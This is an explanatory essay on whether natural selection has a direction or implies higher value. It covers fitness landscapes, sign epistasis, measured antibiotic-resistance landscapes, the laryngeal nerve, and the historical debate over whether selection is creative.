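# Does natural selection have a direction or imply a higher value, and does intelligence help species survive?

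## What does it mean to say that evolution is going somewhere?

Evolution is change in the inherited make-up of a population over generations. Natural selection is one of the processes that cause it. It happens when heritable differences between individuals affect how many offspring they leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*.

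People use the phrase "going somewhere" to make at least four claims about evolution, some of which could be true while others are false. They often picture evolution as a climb from microbes to fish to apes to humans, with each stage cleverer than the last and in some way better. Critics reply that selection has no aim and favours only what works at the moment, and that cockroaches and rats do extremely well though nobody considers them the high point of evolution. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which claim is meant.

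### What natural selection is

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. In the later of the two versions given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, individuals of a species differ from one another (variation), offspring at least roughly resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction).

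Darwin used wolves to illustrate natural selection. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey, is less likely to starve, and so tends to leave more pups, which also have longer legs. Suppose one wolf in ten has long legs, long-legged wolves leave 2.2 surviving pups for every 2 that the others leave, and pups copy their parents exactly. The long-legged share of the next generation is then (0.1 × 2.2) / (0.1 × 2.2 + 0.9 × 2), or about 10.9 per cent. If the same advantage holds in every generation, the share reaches a half after about 23 generations and nine-tenths after about 46.

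That sum is the simplest mathematical model of selection, and it idealises a lot. Godfrey-Smith points out in *Evolution and Natural Selection* that real inheritance is noisy, and the noise can cancel the effect of selection. If taller animals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, the population may not change.

Selection also needs variation to act on, which mutations, or random changes in DNA, supply. Mutations have causes, but Michigan State University's *Evolution* explains that they are random in the sense that whether one happens has nothing to do with how useful it would be. A wolf that would benefit from longer legs is no more likely to have long-legged pups.

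Genetic drift, by contrast, is change by luck. If a rockslide kills most of the long-legged wolves, short legs become more common, even though long legs are better for hunting. Taken literally, Lewontin's third condition would make this selection too, since the short-legged wolves left more pups. Most biologists therefore add that the trait itself must cause the difference in the number of offspring. Evolution is the sum of all these processes, together with the movement of individuals between populations.

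The three conditions do not include a destination. Godfrey-Smith reads both Darwin's summary and Lewontin's as saying that local, short-term advantage drives change, without foresight. Nor do the conditions guarantee that a population will keep changing. Some plant species have two forms of flower, which Darwin thought useful because it encourages crossing between plants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained this by selection, although both forms persist.

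### Four claims

Someone who believes that evolution is going somewhere may have any of these in mind:

1. Natural selection has a goal.
2. Evolution has a direction, meaning a sustained change in some measurable trait over time.
3. That direction is toward intelligence.
4. That direction is good.

The third claim presupposes the second, and so does the fourth. Otherwise very little follows from one to the next.

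Evolution could have a direction even though selection has no goal. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* compares a stockbroker, whose actions are explained by the goal of profit, with a stock market, which has outcomes but no goal. It uses the comparison to show that genes do not aim at anything, but a market with no goal can still rise for forty years. A goal does not guarantee a direction either, since the purpose of a thermostat is to keep the temperature steady.

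A direction need not be toward intelligence either. Many cave animals descend from sighted ancestors and lost their sight over generations. This is a sustained change in a measurable trait, but it has nothing to do with problem solving. Eyes are a burden in the dark because they are useless there and can still get irritated or injured.

Suppose a lineage of wolves became cleverer over a million years. The deer would be worse off, and the wolves might be no happier. Calling the change *progress* means judging it an improvement by some standard, and we can't get that standard from the measurements. In 1988 the biologist Francisco Ayala proposed that scientists study whether there is directional change and leave aside whether the change is an improvement. The choice of standard matters too. In "On the Darwinian View of Progress", published in the *London Review of Books*, the economist Amartya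 Sen objected that ranking species by how "high" they are attends to what creatures are and neglects what they can do or be. He proposed judging progress by the quality of the lives they can lead, which means a species could become more intelligent without making progress.

### Intelligence and brain size

Intelligence here means the ability to learn from experience and to solve problems that the animal has not met before. A rat shows intelligence when it learns its way through an unfamiliar maze, but a well-engineered web is not evidence of intelligence if the spider builds it by an inherited routine.

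This is difficult to measure across species. Few tests are fair to both a crow and a dolphin, and nobody can test an extinct animal. Skulls do fossilise, though, and the space inside one gives a fair estimate of the size of the brain. Size alone would put whales far above people, largely because big bodies come with big brains. Biologists therefore use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for its body. The best-known version is the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, which the psychologist Harry Jerison worked out for mammals:

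EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams.

A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, and so an EQ of about 7. A hippopotamus has an EQ of about 0.3. Richard Dawkins quoted both EQs in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He wrote that humans may not literally be 23 times as clever as hippos, but he thought the figures were still informative.

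Relative brain size is an imperfect proxy for intelligence. A person's EQ can fall from 7 to about 5.8 if they gain 20 kilograms, with no change in the brain, and a lineage whose bodies shrink faster than their brains will seem to be getting smarter. Brains also run senses and muscles, so extra tissue need not go into problem solving. Brains of equal weight can also differ inside, since parrots and crows pack their neurons much more tightly than monkeys do. An essay in Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* compares the cortex, the outer layer of the brain most involved in making new associations, across four species. Flattened out, a human's would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet, a monkey's a postcard and a rat's a stamp. Despite these large differences, the essay argues that a purely quantitative account of human intelligence seems incomplete.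 Relative brain size is still useful because there is often nothing better, but a result that rests on it alone deserves some suspicion.

### From a ladder to an argument

The belief that living things form a rising series is much older than the theory of evolution. Medieval and early modern scholars arranged the world in a chain of being, which ran from minerals through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. According to *From the Chain of Being to the Ladder of Creation*, the rough ranking of animals was based largely on how conscious they seemed.

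The chain was at first static, but in the eighteenth century, as hopes for social progress spread, it became what Michael Ruse, in Big Questions Online's *Does Evolution Have a Direction?*, calls an escalator. In 1809 the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that an inherent tendency drives each lineage separately toward greater complexity. In his view, simple creatures still exist because nature keeps generating new ones.

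Darwin wrote both for and against the idea that evolution progresses. In *Notebook B*, written in 1837 and 1838, he said that the simplest organisms cannot help becoming more complicated, and that "if we look to first origin there must be progress". But later in the same notebook he wrote, "It is absurd to talk of one animal being higher than another." He observed that people rank the animals with the most developed intellect highest, whereas a bee would doubtless go by instinct. In the closing pages of the *Origin*, he celebrated "the production of the higher animals", but he also wrote in the book that selection tends only to make each creature as perfect as its local competitors, or slightly more so. In *To Alpheus Hyatt*, an 1872 letter to the American palaeontologist, he wrote that he was convinced that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists".

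These statements conflict less than they seem. A person can reject the idea of an inner drive upward and still expect competition to produce improvement in the long run, and the philosopher Timothy Shanahan attributes roughly this view to Darwin. Depew accepts this reading in *The Evolution of Darwinism*, a review of Shanahan's book of the same name, and describes Darwin as believing in something more than a mere trend but less than evolution directed by an agent such as God.

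By contrast, an essay in *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) attributes to Darwin's theory a fixed end, the human being as a moral creature. That is hard to reconcile with an analogy Darwin made in 1868, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Darwin (1809–1882)*. A builder makes a house from stones that have piled up at the foot of a cliff, without reshaping any of them. Every stone has its shape for physical reasons, but it would be odd to conclude that the cliff crumbled as it did for the sake of the house. Darwin thought of variation in the same way.

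Many biologists of the late nineteenth century accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection could explain it. Some turned to orthogenesis, the hypothesis that an internal drive pushes lineages along a straight line. Wilhelm Haacke coined the word in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it in 1898, using the evolution of the horse as one of his examples. Some versions were openly teleological, meaning that they explained evolution by the end it served. Carl Nägeli had proposed one in 1884, based on an "inner perfecting principle". Eimer looked for physical causes instead. Some supporters of orthogenesis thought that a trend could drive a species to extinction, so believing that evolution had a direction did not always mean believing that the direction was good.

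By the 1940s biologists had combined Mendel's account of inheritance with natural selection, and they could explain both straight-looking and irregular trends by selection acting on undirected mutations, without any inner drive. According to TalkOrigins, the idea of progress quietly dropped out of this new synthesis, and working biologists had abandoned it by the 1970s. The few exceptions included Theodosius Dobzhansky and Julian Huxley, who also tried to build an ethics on it.

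Ruse, who spent years on the history of the idea, found that progress had vanished from the professional journals but lived on in presidential addresses, museum displays and books for the general reader. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson kept it out of his technical books of 1944 and 1953 but included plenty of it in a popular book published between them. Ruse thinks evolutionary biologists wanted their field to be taken seriously as a science, and talk of progress sounded ideological. In Big Questions Online, he even suggests that many professional evolutionists, if not most, still think there has to be a direction that leads to us. He cites no survey, so this is best taken as an informed impression. Still, his history makes the journals' silence poor evidence that biologists had examined progress and refuted it.

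The debate has continued since. Dawkins and the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris have both argued on Darwinian grounds that evolution has a direction, against Stephen Jay Gould, the best-known opponent of the idea of progress. The persistent difficulty, as Shanahan (2009) describes it in *Is Evolution Progressive?*, is that the history of life looks like the gradual emergence of more advanced forms, but every supposed example of progress meets a counterexample.

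### The critics' argument

Critics of the upward path rarely put their whole case in one place. The psychologist Del Thiessen says that selection leads toward "no particular end" and works like a sieve, letting some traits through and stopping others. The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski told Ruse in an interview that intelligence is only one adaptation among many, and that being fast and very stupid is also a good one for a herd animal. Combined and filled out, the argument is as follows.

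1. Natural selection is local and greedy. It favours whatever raises reproduction now, and cannot accept a present loss for the sake of a later gain.
2. Natural selection is subtractive. It removes variants and creates nothing.
3. Selection favours traits that beat their rivals within a population, so a trait can spread without leaving the population better off.
4. Selection has no general bias toward complexity, and the appearance of complex organisms over time does not show one.
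5. Selection has no general bias toward intelligence, which spreads only where its benefits exceed its costs.
6. Cockroaches and rats are very hard to eliminate although they are not especially intelligent, so the survival of species does not track intelligence.
7. Even if evolution had a direction, that would not make the direction good.
8. Therefore natural selection is not a path upward, and its products do not show us what is of higher value.

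Evolution could have a direction even if selection favors only what helps organisms now, just as a market can rise without anyone planning it. The case against a trend toward complexity or intelligence therefore needs evidence from fossils and living animals, because the way selection works does not settle the question. If a direction in evolution would not make anything good, then the conclusion that evolution implies no higher value still holds, even if the critics are wrong about cockroaches, complexity and brains.

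## Why can natural selection not look ahead?

The critics' first premise is that natural selection is local and greedy. "Local" means that whether a mutation spreads depends on its effect now, compared with the other variants that exist now. Selection cannot favor a variant that no animal carries, however useful it would be. Suppose a larger heart would help a long-legged wolf hunt but would only burn extra food in a short-legged one. If the larger heart appears before long legs do, its carriers leave fewer pups and it dies out, even if it would have been useful a thousand generations later.

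Computer scientists call a search method greedy if it always takes the step with the largest immediate gain, which is a stronger condition than being local. Selection is local in the sense just given but only roughly greedy, and the difference affects where populations end up.

### Peaks and valleys

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright suggested picturing fitness as height on a map of every possible genotype, or genetic make-up. On this map, called a fitness landscape, genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours, and a genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a local peak. Wright wrote that in a rugged landscape "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but that there may be countless higher peaks separated from it by valleys (quoted in Kaznatcheev, 2013, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*). For Wright, the problem of evolution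 was to explain how a species could keep getting from lower peaks to higher ones.

An example with eight genotypes is enough to show the problem. Each genotype has three loci, or positions in the DNA, and each locus has either its original form (0) or a mutant form (1). The population starts at 000, and the fitness values below are made up.

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
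| 000 | 1.00 | 100, 010 |
| 100 | 1.05 | none |
| 010 | 1.03 | 011 |
| 001 | 0.98 | 000, 101, 011 |
| 110 | 1.02 | 100, 010, 111 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 100, 111 |
| 011 | 1.10 | none |
| 111 | 1.04 | 011 |

A greedy walk always moves to the fittest neighbour. From 000 it goes to 100, which has a fitness of 1.05, rather than to 010, at 1.03. It stops at 100 because every neighbour is less fit. Someone who could see the whole table would go to 010 first, because it leads on to 011, at 1.10.

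The trap exists because the mutations interact. The third mutation lowers fitness by 2 per cent on its own (from 1.00 to 0.98) but raises it by nearly 7 per cent if the second is already there (from 1.03 to 1.10). Biologists call it sign epistasis when whether a mutation helps or harms depends on which other mutations the organism has. Between the first two mutations, the effect runs both ways, because each helps alone but does harm once the other is present. In a review of the theory, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) explain that a landscape without neutral mutations can have more than one peak only if it contains at least one pair that interacts in this way.

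Without sign epistasis, a fitness landscape has only one peak and every uphill step leads closer to it, so selection would do as well as a planner. How much the inability to look ahead limits selection therefore depends on the shape of real landscapes, which has to be measured.

### Why "greedy" is an approximation

A real population at 000 may take either of the two uphill steps. Mutations turn up one at a time and at random, so 010 may appear and spread before anything carries 100. Luck also removes most new mutations while they are still rare, including useful ones. For a single new copy in a population of N individuals, each with one set of genes, the chance of eventually taking over is roughly

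(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where s is the mutation's advantage. The formula goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In a large population it gives 100, with its 5 per cent advantage, a 9.5 per cent chance, and it gives 010 a 5.8 per cent chance. If the two mutations arise equally often, about 62 per cent of populations will go to 100 and get stuck. The other 38 per cent will go to 010 and then to the higher peak, which a strictly greedy walk from 000 never reaches.

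Theorists often use a simpler model, the random adaptive walk, in which every fitter neighbour is equally likely to be the next step. Half of these walks from 000 reach 011. Averaged over all eight starting genotypes in this landscape, the random walk reaches the higher peak two-thirds of the time, while the greedy walk, which always takes the largest gain, reaches it half the time.

Population size affects how good the greedy approximation is. In one simulation study that Srivastava and colleagues describe, larger populations behaved more greedily because mutations of large effect spread more readily than others. In still larger populations, individuals with two new mutations appeared often enough to cross fitness valleys, and outcomes became less predictable again. "Uphill" is therefore a safer description of selection than "greedy". It still supports the critics' main point, because neither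 kind of walk passes through lower fitness to reach higher fitness later.

### What measured landscapes look like

For decades biologists had few real landscapes to test this on. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations together raise resistance to one such drug, cefotaxime, by a factor of about 100,000. They can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The team built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured how much cefotaxime the bacteria could withstand with each. In 102 of the orders, at least one step failed to increase resistance, so selection for resistance would favour every step in only the other 18.

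One of the five mutations, M182T, shows how a path gets blocked. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable, and M182T restores the stability. Bacteria with both mutations withstand more than twenty times as much of the drug as bacteria with G238S alone. But M182T has no benefit by itself, because there is no lost stability to restore. Selection for resistance therefore cannot favor M182T before G238S is present, although an engineer who knew that G238S was coming could add M182T first.

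Selection could still reach the best enzyme despite these interactions. The landscape has a single peak, and taking the most beneficial mutation at each step, according to the team's measurements, leads to it. But the interactions restricted the order in which the mutations could accumulate. Half of all populations would follow just two to four of the orders, depending on how much a mutation's benefit affects its chance of spreading. The experiment covered only five mutations and one drug, and it left out genes that bacteria pick up from one another.

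*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) maps a far larger landscape, produced by varying nine DNA letters in a gene of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The gene encodes the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim targets. Nine letters give 4^9, or 262,144, variants, and the team measured the fitness of 99.7 per cent of them in the presence of the drug. The part they analysed had 514 peaks, of which only 74 were high.

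When the team simulated a million adaptive walks over the measured landscape, 76.5 per cent reached a high peak, whereas Wright's reasoning implies that most populations should end up on a low one. The successful walks took fewer than six steps on average. Most walks reached a high peak because uphill routes to the high peaks start from almost everywhere. The typical high peak was accessible from 69 per cent of the variants, and the typical low peak from only 28 variants out of about 135,000. Chance still decided which high peak a population reached. A thousand walks from the same starting point ended, on average, on about thirty different high peaks.

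Other landscapes are rugged too. Some *E. coli* proteins switch genes on and off by binding to short stretches of DNA. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports that the binding-site landscapes of three such proteins have between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks each. Fewer than 200 peaks in each landscape regulate genes more strongly than the natural site.

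The success rate is not this high on every landscape, though. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation of Papkou and colleagues with almost the same result, then ran it on five landscapes for other molecules. The share of walks that ended on the top 14 per cent of peaks varied from 32.4 per cent, for a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, to 96.9 per cent. On landscapes with randomly assigned fitness, the share was still about 25 per cent. They also found that the trimethoprim landscape was much less rugged than its discoverers had thought, and that success depended mainly on ruggedness.

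All these landscapes cover a tiny part of a genome, which may make traps look more common than they are. If fitness were random, a genotype with n neighbours would be a peak with probability 1/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest. A sequence of nine DNA letters has 27 neighbours, so the probability is 1 in 28. The whole genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters and nearly 14 million neighbours, so it is much less likely to have no fitter neighbour. Li and Zhang point out that peaks inaccessible in small landscapes often become accessible in very large ones. But Srivastava and colleagues describe a standard model in which a few interacting mutations block every long uphill route, however large the landscape gets.

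Wright's worry was therefore reasonable but too general. Selection that cannot look ahead often finds good solutions anyway, and sometimes it misses them.

### A single peak can be too far away

A population can also fail to reach a fitness peak without getting stuck. Some landscapes have only one peak, and every step goes uphill, but the path is too long to finish. Srivastava and colleagues report an example that the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev published in 2019, in which the genotype has only 120 loci. Even if a new beneficial mutation swept through the population every second, which is impossibly fast, the population would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak.

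A later and simpler construction makes it easier to see how this can happen. Vazquez Alferez (2025), in *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints*, links modules of six loci in a chain. As a module goes through its changes, it flips a switch on and later off again, and each flip sends the rest of the chain through its whole sequence. The second module therefore runs twice, the third four times, the fourth eight times, and so on. If T(n) is the number of steps for n modules, then

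T(n) = 7 + 2T(n − 1) = 7(2^n − 1).

A greedy walk takes about 7.3 million steps with 20 modules (120 loci) and nearly 8 × 10^15 steps with 50 modules, or about 250 million years at one step per second.

Foresight would help a great deal here. Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper shows that landscapes of this type have a short uphill route from every genotype, with no more steps than there are loci, which means at most 300 steps for fifty modules. A greedy walk misses this route because some other step always gives a slightly larger gain. Many less greedy methods do far better on the chain of modules, taking a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of the number of loci.

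Choosing beneficial mutations at random, instead of always taking the most beneficial one, does not always help. Kaznatcheev also describes single-peaked landscapes on which such random adaptive walks take impractically long. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, likewise found that on many landscapes the time to adapt grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence.

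These theorems are about landscapes designed mostly to be difficult. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from them, because the models simplify evolution enormously and nobody knows whether such landscapes exist outside mathematics. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) proved a more reassuring result in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, for loci that have two forms and interact in pairs. If the network of interactions has no loops, every uphill path is short, and again the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of loci. Whether real genes interact in a way that makes adaptation quick is an open question.

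Biologists have kept populations of *E. coli* in constant conditions for more than 50,000 generations, and the bacteria were still improving slightly, which fits the idea of a distant peak. But Kaznatcheev concedes that they could instead be moving between nearby peaks. The mathematics shows that selection can always move uphill without reaching the top, but it gives no reason to think that slow adaptation is the rule.

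### A detour in the neck

Anatomy also includes routes that no planner would choose. The recurrent laryngeal nerve carries signals from the brain to the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, it runs past the voice box into the chest, loops under the aorta, and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long.

The route makes sense as a legacy from fish. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short path from the brain to the gills and passes behind one of the arteries there. When the descendants of fish evolved necks, the heart moved down into the chest and pulled the artery with it, and the nerve stayed hooked underneath. Each time the neck grew slightly longer, the nerve stretched a little more, which did very little harm. The embryo would have to develop quite differently to move the nerve to the other side of the artery, and a halfway version would probably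 not work.

The giraffe's nerve is only probably at a local peak, because nobody has tested every small mutation that might shorten it. Kaznatcheev makes the same point about goose bumps, wisdom teeth and other human leftovers. People may be on a local peak, with a valley of lower fitness between them and a body without these leftovers, but no one has checked. The nerve also serves the windpipe and gullet on its way, so the detour isn't entirely wasted. In a small minority of people the nerve on the right side takes the direct route, though usually because an artery is in an abnormal place. Still, the loop is much easier to explain as the result of many small changes to a fish than as the work of a designer who foresaw giraffes.

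### How populations leave a peak

Selection alone cannot take a population down into a valley, but other processes can. Wright thought a species would need migration and genetic drift to move from one peak to another.

Drift is strongest in small populations. Suppose the population in the example is stuck at 100. Its fittest neighbour is 110, whose fitness of 1.02 is almost 3 per cent lower. Kimura's formula gives a single 110 mutant in a population of 50 about one chance in 280 of taking over. In a population of 1,000, the chance is less than one in 10^26. If 110 does take over, the population may evolve straight back to 100, but it may also move to 010 or 111, and from either of those the only step that increases fitness leads to 011.

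Large populations have another way across the valley. A few 110 mutants may survive for some generations without taking over, and one of their descendants may acquire the mutations that make 011. The population then reaches the higher peak, although most of its members were never in the valley. This is rarer when the valley is wider, because the lineage has to survive more unfavourable steps.

Small populations wander more, but they do not generally adapt better as a result. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, modelled populations of different sizes on eight measured landscapes. Larger populations generally reached higher first peaks, and an intermediate size was clearly best on only two of the landscapes.

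Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can help or hinder a population in reaching 011. If some members carry 010 and a few carry 001, a mating between them can produce 011 in one generation, even though 001 is a losing variant on its own. But if the population has already settled on 100 and a single 011 individual appears, that individual will almost certainly mate with a 100. The two differ at all three loci, so any offspring that mixes their genes has one of the other six genotypes, all of which are less fit than either parent. Srivastava and colleagues describe the same pattern in the theory, where recombination speeds up the climb to a nearby peak and then tends to hold the population there.

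Finally, the landscape itself can change. If a run of cold years lowers the fitness of 100 from 1.05 to 0.97 and leaves the other genotypes as they were, 100 is no longer a peak, and every uphill path in the table leads to 011. If the cold lasts long enough, the population will move to 011 and stay there when the old climate returns. The cold will have let the population reach a higher peak that it could not have reached by selection in constant conditions. A different change could just as easily move a population from a high peak to a low one, and a population whose numbers fall too far while it adapts may go extinct.

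The critics' premise therefore needs a small correction. Selection cannot accept a present loss for a later gain, but evolution includes other processes, and populations sometimes lose fitness and then end up fitter than before. This is still not planning, because a higher fitness peak nearby does not make drift or a cold winter more likely.

### Is evolvability a kind of foresight?

Some organisms are better than others at producing useful new variants, a capacity biologists call evolvability. One way to measure it is to count how many different traits a genotype can produce by mutation. If selection can favour evolvability, it may seem to prepare populations for the future.

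The human immune system contains something very like this. When certain white blood cells meet an infection, an enzyme helps raise the mutation rate in their antibody genes about a millionfold, according to Kaznatcheev. The cells whose antibodies bind best then multiply, so the body can develop antibodies within days against a germ that none of its ancestors met. The genetic code is another possible case. Similar amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, tend to have similar codes, so a random mutation often makes only a mild change. Papkou and colleagues think this may help explain why so many of the high peaks in their landscape shared approaches.

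Ordinary selection could favour the immune system's ability to make new antibodies because infections are frequent. Ancestors with this ability survived infections more often, and it helped them many times within a single lifetime. The mutations are still undirected, and most do not improve the antibody.

Selection is much worse at favoring traits whose benefits arrive late. A higher mutation rate could help a lineage reach a distant fitness peak, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and the harm comes first. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that on rugged landscapes the mutation rate typically evolves to a level below the one that would be best for the population in the long run. Researchers who use artificial evolution to solve engineering problems have met the same obstacle. Letting the mutation rate evolve too worked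 on simple problems, but on complex ones the rate generally settled at a poor level.

Srivastava and colleagues note that it is unknown whether selection has shaped whole fitness landscapes to make them easier to climb. Even if it has, it would have done so by keeping whatever had already helped. An organism that inherits a good way of producing variation is well prepared for a future that resembles its past, but has no special protection against kinds of change its ancestors never faced.

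People also predict the future from experience, but they can imagine a specific event that has never happened, such as a flood in a valley that has always been dry, and build a wall before it comes. Natural selection cannot prepare for a specific event in this way. It can, however, produce animals that do, if planning ahead helped their ancestors leave more offspring.

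## Does natural selection only remove, or does it also build?

The critics' second premise is that natural selection removes variants and creates nothing. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries gave it its best-known form in the early 1900s, when he wrote that "natural selection is a sieve". On this view, mutation supplies the variants and selection only sorts them. The idea is still current. In *The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (2016), the philosopher John Beatty quotes a 2013 guide to common errors in textbooks. Its author, Kevin Padian, advises readers to "leave creativity to the artists", on the grounds that selection only weeds out some individuals before they can reproduce.

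The claim that selection only removes is partly right. Selection does not cause mutations, and within one generation, selection through deaths only removes individuals. If the slowest of a thousand wolf pups starve, every wolf that remains was there at the start. But unlike grains in a sieve, the survivors then breed.

### What the survivors make possible

In *Discovery Institute experts misunderstand natural selection, Part 1* (The Panda's Thumb, 2023), the geneticist Joe Felsenstein uses arithmetic to show why breeding matters. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, which can be different versions, or alleles. Suppose allele A makes up 1 per cent of the copies in a population. If animals mate at random, the chance that one of them has two copies of A is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If selection raises A to 99 per cent, the chance is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, so a combination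 that was rare is now normal for the species. The deaths involved need not leave the population smaller, because almost all populations produce more young than their food or nesting sites can support, and the survivors' offspring replace the animals that died.

Selection can help produce new combinations of alleles from different genes, even if, as a defender of the sieve could argue, a few animals with two copies of A existed all along. Suppose A makes up one in 1,000 copies of its gene, and a useful allele B of another gene makes up one in 10,000. If the two occur independently, one sperm or egg in ten million carries both, so a population of 50,000 animals probably doesn't contain the combination. If selection then favours each allele for its own separate benefit until both reach 50 per cent, a quarter of all sperm and eggs will carry the pair. Recombination joins the two alleles, but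 this could rarely happen until selection made both common.

Organisms that reproduce without sex can get a similar result from mutation alone. In the antibiotic experiment by Weinreich and colleagues, the mutation M182T was useful only in bacteria that already had G238S. Suppose a population has a billion bacteria per generation, and M182T arises once in every billion births (both numbers are made up). If one bacterium in a million carries G238S, the useful pair will arise about once in a million generations. If they all carry it, the pair will arise about once per generation. By spreading G238S, selection multiplies by a million the number of bacteria in which M182T is useful, without changing the mutation rate.

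Biologists call selection cumulative when each round starts from what the earlier rounds kept. Throwing twenty dice until they all show six at once takes about 3,700 trillion throws on average. The cumulative method, setting aside each six and rethrowing only the remaining dice, takes about twenty.

The dice example makes natural selection look more effective than it may be, because a six is worth keeping whatever the other dice show, whereas the value of a mutation often depends on the rest of the genome. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, describe this effect in a standard model of evolution. The model starts with a random genome, which might be 5 million DNA letters long. If the letters do not interact, selection eventually changes about three-quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every letter interacts with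 every other, the population gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations on a local peak, where no single mutation would improve fitness, and nearly all of the genome is still random. How much selection can build therefore depends on how the letters interact to affect fitness.

The dice also have a target, twenty sixes, which someone chose in advance, and selection has none.

### A long dispute about creativity

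Biologists have argued since Darwin's time about whether to call selection creative. Before Darwin, the English ornithologist Edward Blyth described a struggle for existence in which the best-equipped animals leave the most offspring. He thought this struggle created nothing new and prevented evolution by removing every animal that departed from the form God had given its species.

Darwin's friend, the geologist Charles Lyell, saw a similar gap in the theory. In 1860 he compared selection to the Hindu gods Vishnu the preserver and Siva the destroyer, and complained that Brahma the creator was missing. Darwin's analogy of the builder who uses fallen stones was partly a reply to this kind of complaint. People who admire the finished house admire the builder's skill, and in the same way, Darwin wrote, variability "sinks to a quite subordinate position" beside selection.

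In 1896, the German biologist August Weismann gave the more concrete example of Japanese cocks whose tail feathers grow six feet long. Breeders chose the birds with the longest tails, the next generation varied around a longer average, and some of those birds had longer tails than any before them. Repeating this produced six-foot tails, though no breeder had started with one.

Weismann was unsure why the whole range should move along with the average. Genetics can explain this. Suppose twenty genes affect tail length, and each has an allele that adds a centimetre. For simplicity, suppose also that each bird has only one copy of each gene. If every lengthening allele has a frequency of 10 per cent, birds have two of them on average, and only about one bird in 100 billion has fifteen or more. If selection raises the frequencies to 70 per cent, about four birds in ten have fifteen or more. Birds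 that in practice never existed before can therefore become common through selection, without any new mutations.

The same example illustrates an objection that de Vries and the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan raised against the Darwinians. Once every bird has all twenty alleles, tails stop getting longer until a new mutation appears. De Vries and Morgan pointed to breeding experiments that had stalled this way. De Vries compared selection to a sieve because a sieve reduces the variety of what goes into it and eventually has to be refilled. The geneticist William Castle bred black-hooded rats until some lines were entirely black and others entirely white, and at first believed that selection had altered the gene itself. He later conceded that selection among existing variants of several genes explained the result better.

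Both sides were partly right. Selection uses up variation, and in the long run it depends on mutation for more. But it also produces organisms that mutation alone would practically never have produced. Depew and Weber, in *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection*, report that the biologists who joined genetics to Darwinism in the 1930s and 1940s made the creativity of selection a defining part of their theory. Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had worked under Morgan for ten years, wrote that selection is "much more than a sieve". Julian Huxley was more even-handed, arguing in 1942 that mutation and selection create anything important only when they work together.

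Stephen Jay Gould went furthest and called the creativity of natural selection the essence of Darwinism. The lecture *Challenges to Neo-Darwinism* gives his reasoning most clearly. When small animals have an advantage, mutation still produces variation in all directions around the average, without favoring small sizes. So if the animals get smaller over the generations, selection must have supplied the direction. Gould later qualified this in *The Pattern of Life's History*. He compared a population under strict Darwinism to a billiard ball that goes wherever the cue of selection sends it, but added that the way organisms develop restricts how they can respond. Where bodies vary more easily in some directions than in others, development also influences the direction of change.

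Beatty thinks calling selection "creative" should mean both that it starts evolutionary change and that it is partly responsible for the variation it later acts on. Darwin's two versions of a story about wolves illustrate the first sense. In one, the pack already contains faster and slower wolves, and nothing evolves until deer become scarce. In the other, evolution begins only when a wolf is born with a new taste in prey. Darwin cut the second version from the fifth edition of the *Origin* after the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that interbreeding would dilute a single new variant until it disappeared. Jenkin assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits, but genes don't blend, so the second version is possible after all. Since evolution can start either way, the first sense of "creative" fits only some cases. The second sense is easier to defend, as long as it isn't taken to mean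 that selection makes useful mutations more likely to occur.

### Does selection explain why this moth is dark?

The philosopher Elliott Sober defended a different limit on selection in 1984. He argued that natural selection explains the make-up of a population, but not why any individual has the traits it has. He compared it to a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can.

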